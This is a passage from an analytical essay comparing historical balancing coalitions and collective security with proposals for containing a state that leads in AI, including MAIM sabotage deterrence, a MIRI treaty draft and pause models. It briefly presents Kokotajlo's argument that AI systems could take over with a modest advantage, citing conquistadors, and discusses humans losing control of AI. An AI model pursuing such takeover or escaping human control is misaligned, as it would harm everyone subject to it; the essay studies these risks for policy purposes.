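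Unlike AI, a nuclear bomb does little to speed up the design of a better one. If a leader doubled its strength every six months, a rival four years behind would be eight doublings behind, or 256 times weaker. Theft might work faster with AI, however, because while Fuchs could pass on drawings but not plutonium, a spy who stole an AI model would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it.

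### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* uses three much faster conquests to argue that AI might take over with only a modest advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men in 1519 and took the Aztec capital in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, which gave Portugal great influence over trade in the Indian Ocean.

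Kokotajlo argued that these men had better technology and more relevant experience than their opponents, but that neither advantage was overwhelming. They controlled a tiny share of the world's resources and knew little about the places they attacked. If they could still conquer large regions, a small group of AI systems might do so too without first becoming vastly superior to everyone else.

The usual reply is that the Europeans had a lot of help. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed huge numbers of people, including the Aztec emperor. Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs greatly outnumbered the Spaniards in the army that besieged the capital. The Incas had just fought a civil war. Disease does not explain Afonso's victories, because his opponents had lived with much the same diseases as the Portuguese. But he mainly captured ports and left the large inland states alone.

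The objection about local allies only partly weakens the analogy, because an AI or a state with advanced AI could also look for allies and offer them help against their existing enemies. Disease weakens the analogy more, since the Spaniards did not plan the epidemics and could not have won so quickly without them.

The Spanish conquest of the Americas also provides some evidence that many small powers resist better than a few large ones. The Aztec and Inca empires had capitals that an invader could seize and subjects who were used to paying tribute to a central ruler. The Maya lived in many separate states, and the Spanish did not conquer the last of them until 1697. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no central ruler and kept much of their territory independent until the late nineteenth century. Spain may have tried less hard against the Maya and Mapuche because their lands offered less gold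 and silver and the terrain was difficult. Still, disabling one government is easier than disabling dozens, and a large power with all its AI in a few data centres could have a similar weakness.

### How much depends on the choice of cases

The table compares the four longer cases. Strength here means population, territory or economic output, since no single measure fits all of them.

| Leader | Main opponents | Their combined strength | Time taken to unite | What decided the outcome |
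|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | Six states | Greater than Qin's until about 257 BCE | First alliances within about 30 years, none lasting | Qin broke up alliances and grew with each conquest |
| France | Four great powers and several smaller states | About three times France's population in 1800 | 21 years for all four great powers | Losses in Russia, defecting allies and a coalition that held |
| East India Company | Five or six large Indian states | Much greater than the Company's at first | Partial alliances in 1764 and around 1780 | Local allies, Bengal's taxes and divided opponents |
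| United States | The Soviet Union | Perhaps a third of the American economy | No coalition needed | Few bombs, Soviet land power and rapid imitation |

Qin and the Company won because they never had to fight all their opponents at once. Most of the quarrels they exploited predated the threat they posed, and neither needed to be stronger than the rest combined until late. France used the same approach for years but could not conquer Britain or force Russia to surrender. The Soviet Union was also too large and too well armed for the United States to defeat without heavy losses. These two failures suggest that containment depends more on having at least one large opponent that the leader cannot readily defeat than on the exact number of opponents.

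Other cases could support a different lesson. In the seventh century BCE Chu was the strongest state in China, and first Qi and then Jin led alliances that checked it. Using Chu instead of Qin would suggest that several medium-sized states can contain a stronger one. The conquistadors look less formidable if we include Pánfilo de Narváez, who landed in Florida with about 300 men in 1528, of whom only four survived. Afonso also failed to capture Aden in 1513.

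Kang (2013), in *International Relations Theory and East Asian History*, warns against picking convenient evidence from a rich historical record. The risk is especially high here because famous conquests attract more attention than attempts that failed early. Unlike historians, governments in China before 284 BCE did not know which state would eventually win, and many prepared for the wrong threat.

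## The record of collective security coalitions

Under collective security, governments promise in advance to help resist any state that becomes dangerous, so they don't need to predict which one will. Unlike an alliance against a particular enemy, this arrangement also binds states that have no stake in the quarrel. Kissinger (1994), in *Diplomacy*, compares it to criminal law, which also doesn't specify the offender beforehand.

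Lagon's *The Illusions of Collective Security* describes a middle ground between alliances against a named enemy and collective security, in which members of a group promise to help each other against any outside threat without naming one. Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia and Romania did this in the 1920s, when each had a different dangerous neighbour. Lagon thinks that alliances with a named enemy have worked best and collective security worst. This may be due more to motives than to treaties, because states that already share an enemy have a reason to fight regardless of what they have signed.

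### The argument over a general promise

Charles and Clifford Kupchan made a well-known case for collective security in the early 1990s. They argued that when each state balances only for itself, an aggressor may face a coalition barely stronger than it is, and may risk attacking. If every state has promised to act, the aggressor should expect overwhelming force. The Kupchans also thought that states would fear each other less under agreed rules, and that a state breaking the rules would stand out. If distant members failed to help, the states under direct threat would still fight, so the victim would be no worse off than without the promise.

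The toy case of a leader with a strength of 60 shows how much such a promise could help. At least seven of ten powers of 10 must oppose the leader. Suppose five feel threatened and are certain to fight, so at least two of the other five must join them. If each of those five joins with probability 0.2, the coalition has a 0.26 chance of being strong enough. If a promise raises each one's probability to 0.5, that chance rises to 0.81. If there are instead two powers of 50 and only one feels threatened, both must fight, and the same promise raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.5. A general promise that states believe therefore helps more when strength is divided.

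The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1994 that states have little reason to believe the promise of collective security. He listed nine conditions it has to meet, among them that members agree on who the aggressor is, turn against their friends, work with old enemies, and share the burden rather than leave it to others. They must also respond quickly and give up much of their freedom to decide when to go to war. He answered the Kupchans' last point by arguing that if the promise fails, a state that relied on it and neglected its own arms and alliances is worse off than if nobody had promised anything.

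The Kupchans themselves doubted that full collective security was practical and preferred a concert, in which a small group of great powers manages security together. Mearsheimer replied that a concert is a product of the balance of power and usually lasts only a few years. The one successful example, the Concert of Europe, worked fairly well from 1815 to 1823.

AI makes it harder to agree on who the aggressor is. A promise to resist aggression takes effect when one state attacks another, but a government that trains a better model has not attacked anyone. By the time it does something everyone recognises as aggression, the others may no longer be able to stop it. Proposed AI treaties try to set an earlier trigger, but the coalitions of the past century all formed after an invasion.

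### Three tests

Italy's invasion of Ethiopia, North Korea's invasion of South Korea, and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait are often treated as tests of collective security. The League of Nations organised the response to the first, and its successor, the United Nations, organised the responses to the other two.

| | Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Korea, 1950–53 | Kuwait, 1990–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressor | Italy, the weakest of the great powers | North Korea, a small state that China later joined | Iraq, a regional power |
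| Participants | About 50 states agreed to sanctions | 16 states sent combat forces to help South Korea | More than 30 states sent forces |
| Main source of outside force | None | United States: 88 percent of foreign troops at the end | United States: about three quarters of the troops |
| From attack to sanctions | 46 days | Same-day call to deny North Korea help; seven months for an embargo on China | 4 days |
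| From attack to fighting by outsiders | Never | About 2 days in the air, 10 on the ground | 168 days |
| What the coalition held back | Oil, coal, steel, closing the Suez Canal, force | Attacks on Chinese territory, nuclear weapons | An advance on Baghdad |
| Result | Italy conquered Ethiopia | The war ended near the old border | Iraq lost Kuwait |

### Ethiopia

The League had plenty of warning before Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Italian and Ethiopian troops had clashed in December 1934, and for months before the invasion Italy shipped soldiers through the Suez Canal, which Britain controlled. Within days of the invasion, the League's Council found Italy to be the aggressor. Only Austria, Hungary and Albania, all close to Italy, refused to take part in sanctions.

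Britain and France had the navies to cut Italy off from its army in Africa, but they wanted Italy's help against Germany. In 1934, after Austrian Nazis murdered their country's chancellor, Mussolini had sent troops to the Austrian border as a warning to Hitler. In April 1935 Britain, France and Italy had jointly condemned German rearmament. As long as Italy was friendly, France could move divisions from the Alps to the Rhine, and Britain could avoid risking ships in the Mediterranean that it might soon need against Japan.

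Britain and France tried to punish Italy for invading Ethiopia without losing its support. League members stopped selling Italy arms, lending it money and buying its goods, but kept selling it oil, which its army most needed. In December 1935 the British and French foreign ministers secretly agreed on a plan to give Italy large parts of Ethiopia. The plan leaked within days, and the British minister resigned.

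In February 1936 a League committee estimated that an oil embargo on Italy would take three to three and a half months to work, if the United States, which was not a member, did not increase its sales. Italy captured the Ethiopian capital on 5 May. An embargo begun in February would have been slightly too late, but one begun with the other sanctions in November might have worked by early March. Hitler's interpreter later recalled Mussolini saying that oil sanctions would have forced him to withdraw within a week, though Mussolini may have been exaggerating.

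Several smaller members were willing to go further than Britain and France. Canada's delegate proposed adding oil, coal, iron and steel to the embargo, but his government disowned the proposal. Romania, one of Italy's main oil suppliers, was ready to stop selling if the other suppliers did. Yugoslavia, which had sent about a fifth of its exports to Italy, gave up most of that trade. It also joined Greece and Turkey in promising to help Britain if Italy attacked the British fleet because of the sanctions. Switzerland did less than the others. It refused to stop buying Italian goods and banned arms sales to Ethiopia as well as Italy.

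Many small states accepted real losses, which fits poorly with the expectation that they leave the work to large ones. But nothing they could do without Britain and France would have stopped the Italian army, and after the effort failed they were no longer as willing to take part. In July 1936 seven European members, including Sweden, the Netherlands and Switzerland, declared that they no longer felt bound to join sanctions automatically. Yugoslavia turned to Germany to replace its lost trade.

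Britain and France lost Italy as an ally against Germany anyway. Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in March 1936, while the sanctions on Italy were still in force, and Italy aligned itself with Germany that autumn. A government might similarly refuse to act against a state with runaway AI because it wants that state's help against a more familiar enemy.

### Why governments waited in the 1930s

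Savic and Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, doubt that buck-passing explains most of the failure to oppose Hitler. Based on mathematical models, they suggest that states more often postpone balancing than leave it to someone else. Balancing requires definite sacrifices now to prevent greater but uncertain future harm, so waiting is attractive if the danger may never arrive or the state will be better prepared later. They conclude that uncertainty about a rising state's capabilities causes more trouble than uncertainty about its intentions.

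If a government waits because it feels unready, a firmer promise from allies solves only part of the problem. The government also needs time or better information. In 1938 Britain overestimated the German air force and had only just begun to receive modern fighters. A year later it had many more of them and a working chain of radar stations. But Germany used the same year to take over Czechoslovakia, whose tanks it then used against France. Historians still disagree about which side gained more from the delay.

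Smaller European states had less to gain by waiting, because they could not have matched Germany however much they prepared. Savic and Shirkey describe those in East Central Europe as either bandwagoning or "hiding", that is, recognising a threat and deliberately doing nothing about it. Belgium, further west, gave up its military agreement with France in 1936 and returned to neutrality, but Germany invaded it in 1940.

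Japan seized Manchuria from China in 1931. Kissinger notes that no League member was ready to fight Japan, whose navy dominated the region, or to cut trade with it during the Depression. The League sent a commission of inquiry, which Japan had recommended. Czechoslovakia, Ireland, Spain and Sweden, which had no territory nearby for Japan to attack, pressed the League to condemn it. Siam, which was much closer, was the only state to abstain when the League criticised Japan in 1933. Siam became Japan's ally in December 1941, after fighting it for a few hours.

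Large states also put off a confrontation with Japan. China's government spent years fighting Communists at home before it resisted Japan in earnest in 1937. The Soviet Union sent China aircraft and pilots, which kept Japan busy in China, and then signed a neutrality pact with Japan in 1941. The United States kept selling Japan most of its oil until the summer of 1941, partly to gain time to build a larger navy. Japan attacked about four months after the sales stopped, before most of the new ships were ready.

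Both large and small states delayed, but only the large ones could use the time to build forces that might change the outcome. Against a state with a runaway AI lead, waiting would usually leave even large states worse off. The exception is when a state can use the time to finish a preparation, such as repairing its networks or hiding its missiles. A few months of that work could be worth more than an early but hopeless confrontation.

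### Korea

When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the Security Council could act only because the Soviet Union, North Korea's sponsor, was boycotting the Council's meetings. The United States could act quickly because it had four divisions in Japan. The first ground troops from another outside country, two British battalions from Hong Kong, arrived two months after the invasion. By then American and South Korean forces were defending a small area around the port of Pusan.

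At the armistice in 1953, the United Nations command had about 591,000 South Korean and 302,000 American troops. The other 15 countries together had about 39,000, and Ethiopia had more soldiers in Korea than France did. The smaller contingents fought in some important battles, but the coalition would probably have survived without any one of them.

The response weakened when a larger state joined the war. China sent in its army in October 1950 and drove the coalition back past Seoul. The General Assembly took more than three months to call China an aggressor and nearly seven to recommend an embargo on arms, oil and other strategic goods. The coalition did not bomb Chinese territory. American leaders feared a wider war with the Soviet Union, and their allies feared it even more. Britain's prime minister flew to Washington in December after President Truman suggested publicly that he might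 use nuclear weapons.

Partners can therefore make a coalition more cautious. Against a state that leads in AI, they might veto a reckless strike on its data centres, but they might also delay a necessary one.

### Kuwait

Conditions for collective security were unusually good in August 1990. Iraq had plainly invaded and annexed Kuwait, no great power backed it, and the Soviet Union and China both wanted good relations with the United States. Iraq exported almost nothing but oil, most of which left through pipelines that Turkey and Saudi Arabia could close. By December the CIA estimated that sanctions had stopped more than 90 percent of Iraq's imports and 97 percent of its exports. Iraq still did not leave Kuwait, and the coalition drove it out by force early in 1991.

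The coalition's five and a half months of preparation did little harm, because an isolated Iraq could hardly grow stronger. In the same time, a state that doubled its strength every six months would have become almost 1.9 times as strong.

Kissinger calls the Gulf War coalition an American enterprise in all but name. The United States sent a large force before any international consensus existed, and other governments could influence American actions only by joining. Lagon describes the coalition as a core of NATO members plus some regional powers, with the United Nations as a meeting place. Hendrickson (1993), in *The Ethics of Collective Security*, suggests that some smaller states may have joined to avoid offending their larger partner. The United States gave them reason to stay on good terms with it by cancelling about $7 billion of Egypt's debt and cutting off most of its aid to Yemen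 after Yemen voted against using force.

The United States still depended on smaller partners in the 1991 Gulf War. It could not have assembled half a million troops without Saudi ports and airfields, and other countries paid about $54 billion of the war's $61 billion cost. Wealthy allies will sometimes pay most of a war's cost, especially when the largest member of the coalition asks them for money instead of soldiers.

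### Small powers together, or one large power with followers

The coalitions in Korea and Kuwait, each led by one large power, succeeded. In Ethiopia dozens of smaller states took part, but the large powers held back and the coalition failed. This favours having at least one large power willing to act, but the comparison is imperfect because Italy was a stronger opponent than North Korea or Iraq, and Britain and France had a competing reason to spare it. None of the three cases shows what many small powers determined to fight can do alone.

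The United States led both successful coalitions and is now one of the two leaders in AI. If China had the runaway lead, the United States could again supply most of the force and look for partners among its allies. If the United States had the lead, China would have to organise the coalition and supply most of its force with far fewer allies, and many of the states that followed Washington in 1990 depend on the United States for their defence. Small powers that rely on a large power to organise them therefore need one that is not itself the threat.

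### When the aggressor has a veto

The United Nations Charter lets each of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) block sanctions or military action, including action against itself. The Council therefore cannot authorise anyone to contain either of the leading AI states, the United States and China, if that state objects.

The founders of the United Nations deliberately accepted that the veto would prevent the organisation from acting against the strongest states. According to RAND, President Roosevelt took the Concert of Europe as a guide when he planned a council of great powers. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have joined an organisation that could order a war against it, and such an order would have meant another world war.

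Removing the veto would not give the Security Council an army. The League expelled the Soviet Union two weeks after it attacked Finland in 1939, and Kissinger notes that this did not change Soviet actions. Since 1950 the General Assembly has been able to recommend action when a veto blocks the Council, but its recommendations are not binding. In March 2022, after Russia vetoed a Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, 141 states voted in the Assembly to condemn the invasion. Far fewer imposed sanctions, and India and China bought more Russian oil.

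When Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, Britain and France vetoed UN Security Council resolutions. The General Assembly called for a ceasefire, but American pressure did more to stop the attack. Britain's currency was collapsing, and the United States refused to support a loan until British troops withdrew. Kissinger writes that collective security has never defeated aggression involving a major power. Suez is a partial exception, although it took a superpower to make Britain and France give way. No third state has comparable power over the United States or China today.

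A coalition against a permanent member of the UN Security Council would have to form outside the Council. The UN Charter allows states to defend themselves together after an armed attack, but a growing AI lead is not one. Some governments would refuse to join preventive action without legal authority, and others could use the lack of it as an excuse to stay out. This would hinder a large coalition more than a single rival acting alone.

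### Whether victorious allies stay together

Allies might also hesitate because they expect to become enemies after they win. Many scholars assume they will, either because they quarrel over the spoils or because each becomes the greatest remaining threat to the others. Davis's *Victims of Success?* tests this assumption against five coalitions: those that defeated Napoleon, Russia in the Crimean War, Denmark in 1864, and Germany in each world war.

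Davis looked for two signs that allies had fallen out: they balanced against each other, or they failed to divide the gains because each feared the other would get more. Only the United States and the Soviet Union after 1945 clearly balanced against each other, and Davis found no coalition that split over the gains. Napoleon's enemies renewed their alliance in November 1815 and admitted France three years later. Britain did little when France occupied the Ruhr in 1923, although it disliked the policy and might have feared French power.

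According to Davis, allies who did fall out did so mainly because they disagreed about the postwar political order. American leaders accepted large Soviet territorial gains but objected when Stalin imposed communist governments on Eastern Europe. Churchill sided with the United States, the stronger of his two partners, although a simple balancing theory predicts that he would have joined the weaker. Davis doubts that the Cold War would have happened if the Soviet Union had been a liberal democracy, which is plausible but impossible to test.

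The results depend on how strictly one defines a falling-out. Austria and Prussia beat Denmark together in 1864 and fought each other two years later. Davis attributes the later war to their rivalry over who would unite Germany, but that explanation might not reassure a state worried about a future war with its partner. In January 1815 Britain and Austria also made a secret treaty with defeated France against their allies, Russia and Prussia, though the quarrel soon ended in a compromise.

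Davis's cases are more encouraging than the laboratory contests in which former allies fought each other harder than strangers did. They suggest that partners with similar political aims can safely help a large power win. But these coalitions had only two to four main victors, so they are weak evidence about whether ten would stay together. They also never captured anything like a leading AI system, which one ally could secretly copy and use to start its own runaway lead.

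## Proposals for containing an AI leader

Most AI-specific proposals aim to stop a dangerous project before it produces a finished system that others could copy. Some rely on the United States and China to restrain each other, and others rely on middle powers to restrain both. No government has adopted any of these proposals, so the best available test is to compare their assumptions with the record of deterrence and alliances.

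### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. MAIM would work in four steps:

1. A state learns that a rival is close to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help.
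2. The state concludes that the project will produce either a rival able to dominate it or an AI that nobody controls.
3. It warns the rival. If that fails, it disrupts the project, starting with covert interference and moving on, if necessary, to open cyberattacks, attacks on data centres and wider hostilities.
4. Because the rival expects this, it holds back from the recursion or lets inspectors confirm that its work is less dangerous.

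MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it would last for some years, until states can agree on limits that are easier to verify.

The proposal assumes that states can detect a recursion, that they can disrupt it, and that they would rather risk a war than live under a dominant rival. Hendrycks and Khoja think disruption is feasible because frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground, and because most AI companies have weak security.

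### Detection and red lines

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, published a detailed criticism, *Refining MAIM* (2025). Its conditions for successful deterrence include that the rival cannot reach its goal without crossing a red line, and that others can see it do so. But AI may take over research gradually, leaving no clear point at which to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to win the right to inspect. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs good information before its threat is believable.

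*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found researchers divided on whether red lines would work. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to react.

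But a blackout is a single event that everyone notices, whereas Anthropic's recent speed-up had no moment that a foreign government could have pointed to. Even METR, which had internal data, could only estimate the speed-up. The record since 2025 supports the critics on detection. Governments might still notice a later stage, when thousands of AI systems run a laboratory with hardly any people, but by then they would have little time left to respond.

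### Whether the threat would deter

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND pointed out that a state that gives in to a threat of sabotage loses its AI programme anyway, so it might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. MIRI adds that sabotage usually delays a project rather than ending it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, teams playing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides have continued.

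Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a rival determined to race. If states reserve the harshest sabotage for the riskiest methods, the rival has a reason to choose safer ones. It also has to spend time and money protecting its data centres.

Delaying the leader may be enough to contain it. In the earlier example of a growth race, the leader overtakes the others after 16 months. If it loses two months of progress in every six to repeated sabotage, its strength doubles every nine months instead of every six, and it overtakes them after almost 29 months.

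If delay is not enough, the threat has to include targets unrelated to AI, which makes escalation more likely. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that China would risk even a large cyberattack, because American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of ambiguous threat to show that vague red lines work. If such a threat deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on American data centres.

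Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively.

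Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. A frightened state might attack even if no one had proposed a doctrine, and an agreed series of smaller steps gives it options short of war. That is a good reason to discuss red lines early, but a weaker reason to expect the discussion to succeed, because *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) observes that the main governments have to believe in MAIM before it can work. A government that does not believe in it will see the first act of sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

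States could also reduce the temptation to attack by limiting their own AI capacity. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that countries could cut back their AI infrastructure so that a sudden dash for a dangerous system would take longer. This would give rivals more warning, but the leader would have to give up some of its advantage.

### Sabotage with three or ten parties

Most of this debate assumes two parties, the United States and China. A third party would change their incentives. Suppose three states have AI programmes with strengths of 9, 8 and 5. If the first two sabotage each other and each loses half its strength, they fall to 4.5 and 4, and the third takes the lead. Each of the top two therefore has a reason to hold back, or to attack the third as well.

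The third party could also be a state without much AI. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia, which might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. The leader could not deter such a state by threatening its AI programme, so it would have to threaten something else.

With ten parties, the leader has nine possible saboteurs, each with its own red line. To be safe, it would have to respect the strictest red line of any state able to act. It would also find it harder to identify an attacker, which would protect small states from the retaliation that otherwise gives them a reason to leave sabotage to others.

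Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can trace the sabotage. But they also want early, limited sabotage to serve as a message, and a leading state that doesn't know who sabotaged it cannot negotiate with the saboteur and might punish the wrong state.

Ten small states would probably do more spying and covert sabotage than two large ones, but fewer of them could threaten anything worse. A large rival can credibly threaten to keep escalating because the leader cannot easily crush it. Small states could make the same threat credible only by promising to support each other, which would turn Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) into an alliance.

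### An agreement led by the United States and China

MIRI's solution to the problem of red lines is to draw them much earlier, around things that inspectors can count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty on this basis:

1. The United States and China form an executive council, which can later admit others, and recruit as many countries as possible to the agreement.
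2. Members locate existing AI chips, move them into monitored sites and track new ones.
3. They ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
4. They ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make violations harder to detect. Inspectors interview researchers, and members protect whistleblowers.
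5. Against violators, including countries outside the agreement, they use sanctions first, then cyber operations, and finally seize or disable hardware.

The treaty would set a strict limit on training new models, about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Members could keep using existing AI.

The agreement depends on both governments fearing superintelligence enough to give up the race. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will did not exist in 2025 and that the United States would be giving up its lead. They thought that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

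A country outside the agreement could continue the work it forbids. In a later post defending the draft, MIRI says that researchers could move to such a country, members could hide forbidden work there, and companies free of safety rules could undercut those that follow them. MIRI argues that the agreement can work without every country as long as its members control the supply of advanced chips, which depends on a few companies in a few countries. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, while countries that joined would get access to the members' computing centres for approved uses.

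This is a reasonable argument about countries that have few chips and cannot make them. It would fail if the United States, China or a major chip supplier stayed out. Better algorithms would also weaken it over time. If training became three times as efficient every year, after two years a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what previously took 9 × 10²⁴, which is more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 needed. The draft therefore lets its technical body lower the limits immediately, for 30 days, unless the council objects.

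A greater danger is that one of the two leading members cheats. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as Athens and Sparta against Persia, or the Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan. But those allies faced an external enemy, whereas either leading member of MIRI's agreement could itself build the AI that the agreement is meant to prevent.

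The draft allows inspections at 24 hours' notice and requires a state that withdraws to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip sites. If the United States or China refused to comply, only the other would have much chance of forcing it to. The agreement would then depend on something like MAIM, though with better information and a much earlier red line.

It is unclear whether the two governments are moving in this direction. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* describes signs that they are exploring joint safeguards, particularly to keep the most powerful models away from malign actors. Such safeguards would restrict third parties but do little to stop either superpower from pulling ahead of the other.

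### When a pause serves both sides

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the race to superintelligence make it a trust dilemma, in which informed governments should prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect the other side to. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, then pursuing it could provoke a war, and losing control of it could destroy the state that built it. People who think a pause is unrealistic often describe the race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does.

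Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out when each description is right. In their model, two states each decide whether to race or pause. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI, which harms both. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control costs C. If the other state pauses, it is rational to pause too when

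C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × p − 1

where s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), B measures how much racing improves a state's chances, and p is the chance that the other state wins if both behave alike.

If the winner takes everything (W = 1), the states are equal (p = 0.5) and B is 1.5, one of the values Roussel and colleagues use, the threshold is about 1.6. A mutual pause can then last if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. By a similar formula, each state would pause even against a racing rival if C were above about 8.9.

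There are four possible results, which Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds:

- Preemption: both states race.
- Trust: each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it does not.
- Subversion: the leader pauses, but the follower races to catch up.
- Safe Harmony: both pause, and no other outcome is stable.

The table applies their formulas to two equal states and to a pair in which the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both behaved alike.

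| Cost of losing control, compared with the value of a safe win | Equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 3 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

A clear lead can make a pause either harder or easier, depending on how harmful a disaster would be. When that harm is set at 3, the follower would rather gamble than let the leader win. At 5, the follower fears disaster too much to gamble, and the leader is far enough ahead to be cautious.

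However, in this model the state that is well ahead still wins 88 percent of the time if both pause, and it wins safely. A follower that pauses accepts that the leader will probably dominate it, because the alternative is worse. The model explains how states might avoid a reckless race, but by its standard, a careful leader's complete victory would be a success.

Protecting the state that loses the AI race makes a pause easier. A secure nuclear deterrent might provide this protection, since losing the race would no longer mean losing everything. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for equal states drops from 1.6 to 0.8. If governments put the risk of racing at 5 percent instead of 15, the threshold rises to 2.9, which makes a pause harder.

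Roussel and colleagues modelled only two players, but they expect that more would leave less room for a pause. That is an argument for having few states able to build superintelligence. It applies less to middle powers, most of which would not be in the race and could instead put pressure on the states that are.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite opinion polls, scientists' warnings, and the safety institutes that several governments set up in 2023 and 2024. But governments can worry about safety and still be determined to win. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to claiming that W equals 1.

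### Middle powers on their own

Amadori and colleagues argued in 2025 that a race between superpowers would end in one of three ways: one state gains a decisive strategic advantage, humans lose control of AI, or a state that is falling behind starts a major war. They thought no middle power could reliably prevent this alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI projects by withholding parts of the chip supply, but a superpower would probably replace those parts within a few years. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but such a threat is all or nothing, and it is hard to say exactly what would trigger it.

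They expected many middle powers to choose the "Vassal's Wager", siding with one superpower and hoping it wins. This works only if the patron gets superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war and then respects its ally's independence. If each step had an even chance given the ones before it, the wager would succeed one time in 16. A state that expects to lose anyway might still take it.

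A state can side with a superpower without submitting to it completely. Chatham House describes how the United Arab Emirates used its money and energy to secure access to advanced American models and investment in data centres, and concludes that the country is a valued partner, not a vassal. But such a partner's bargaining power depends on what it supplies, and would shrink if AI and robots later supplied the leader with the same things more cheaply.

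### A coalition of middle powers

In a follow-up, Amadori and colleagues proposed that middle powers act together without waiting for a superpower to lead them:

1. Governments sign an agreement that takes effect only when its signatories have at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population.
2. Members then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and stop importing AI services from them.
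3. They agree in advance on which AI research is unacceptable and on the penalty for each violation. Penalties range from tighter export controls through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation.
4. All members impose each penalty at the same time, which spreads any retaliation among them.
5. In extreme cases, they treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right to defend themselves.
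6. As the coalition grows, staying out becomes more expensive. Eventually one superpower may join to put pressure on the other.

The threshold solves part of the volunteer's dilemma, because nobody has to confront a superpower until enough others have committed. It also puts commitments in place before the danger is obvious, and Battaglini and Palfrey's work suggests that large groups need this.

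Population is the harder of the two conditions to meet. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce about 30 percent of the world's output but have only about 9 percent of its people. The European Union and India alone would barely meet both conditions. In practice, the coalition needs either India or several other populous countries.

Middle powers may not agree on much. According to the German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*, states such as Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria have gained influence but have no common agenda, and their interests sometimes conflict. The Carnegie Endowment expects the United States and China to try to obstruct middle powers' joint initiatives.

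One reader of the proposal objected that the United States could put pressure on members one by one and make early defection attractive. One author agreed that this was a good point and said they had not had time to address it. The author suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but thought the coalition would ultimately depend on members being deeply convinced of the danger. It would be hard to bribe a government that expected even the best outcome of the race to end its country's independence.

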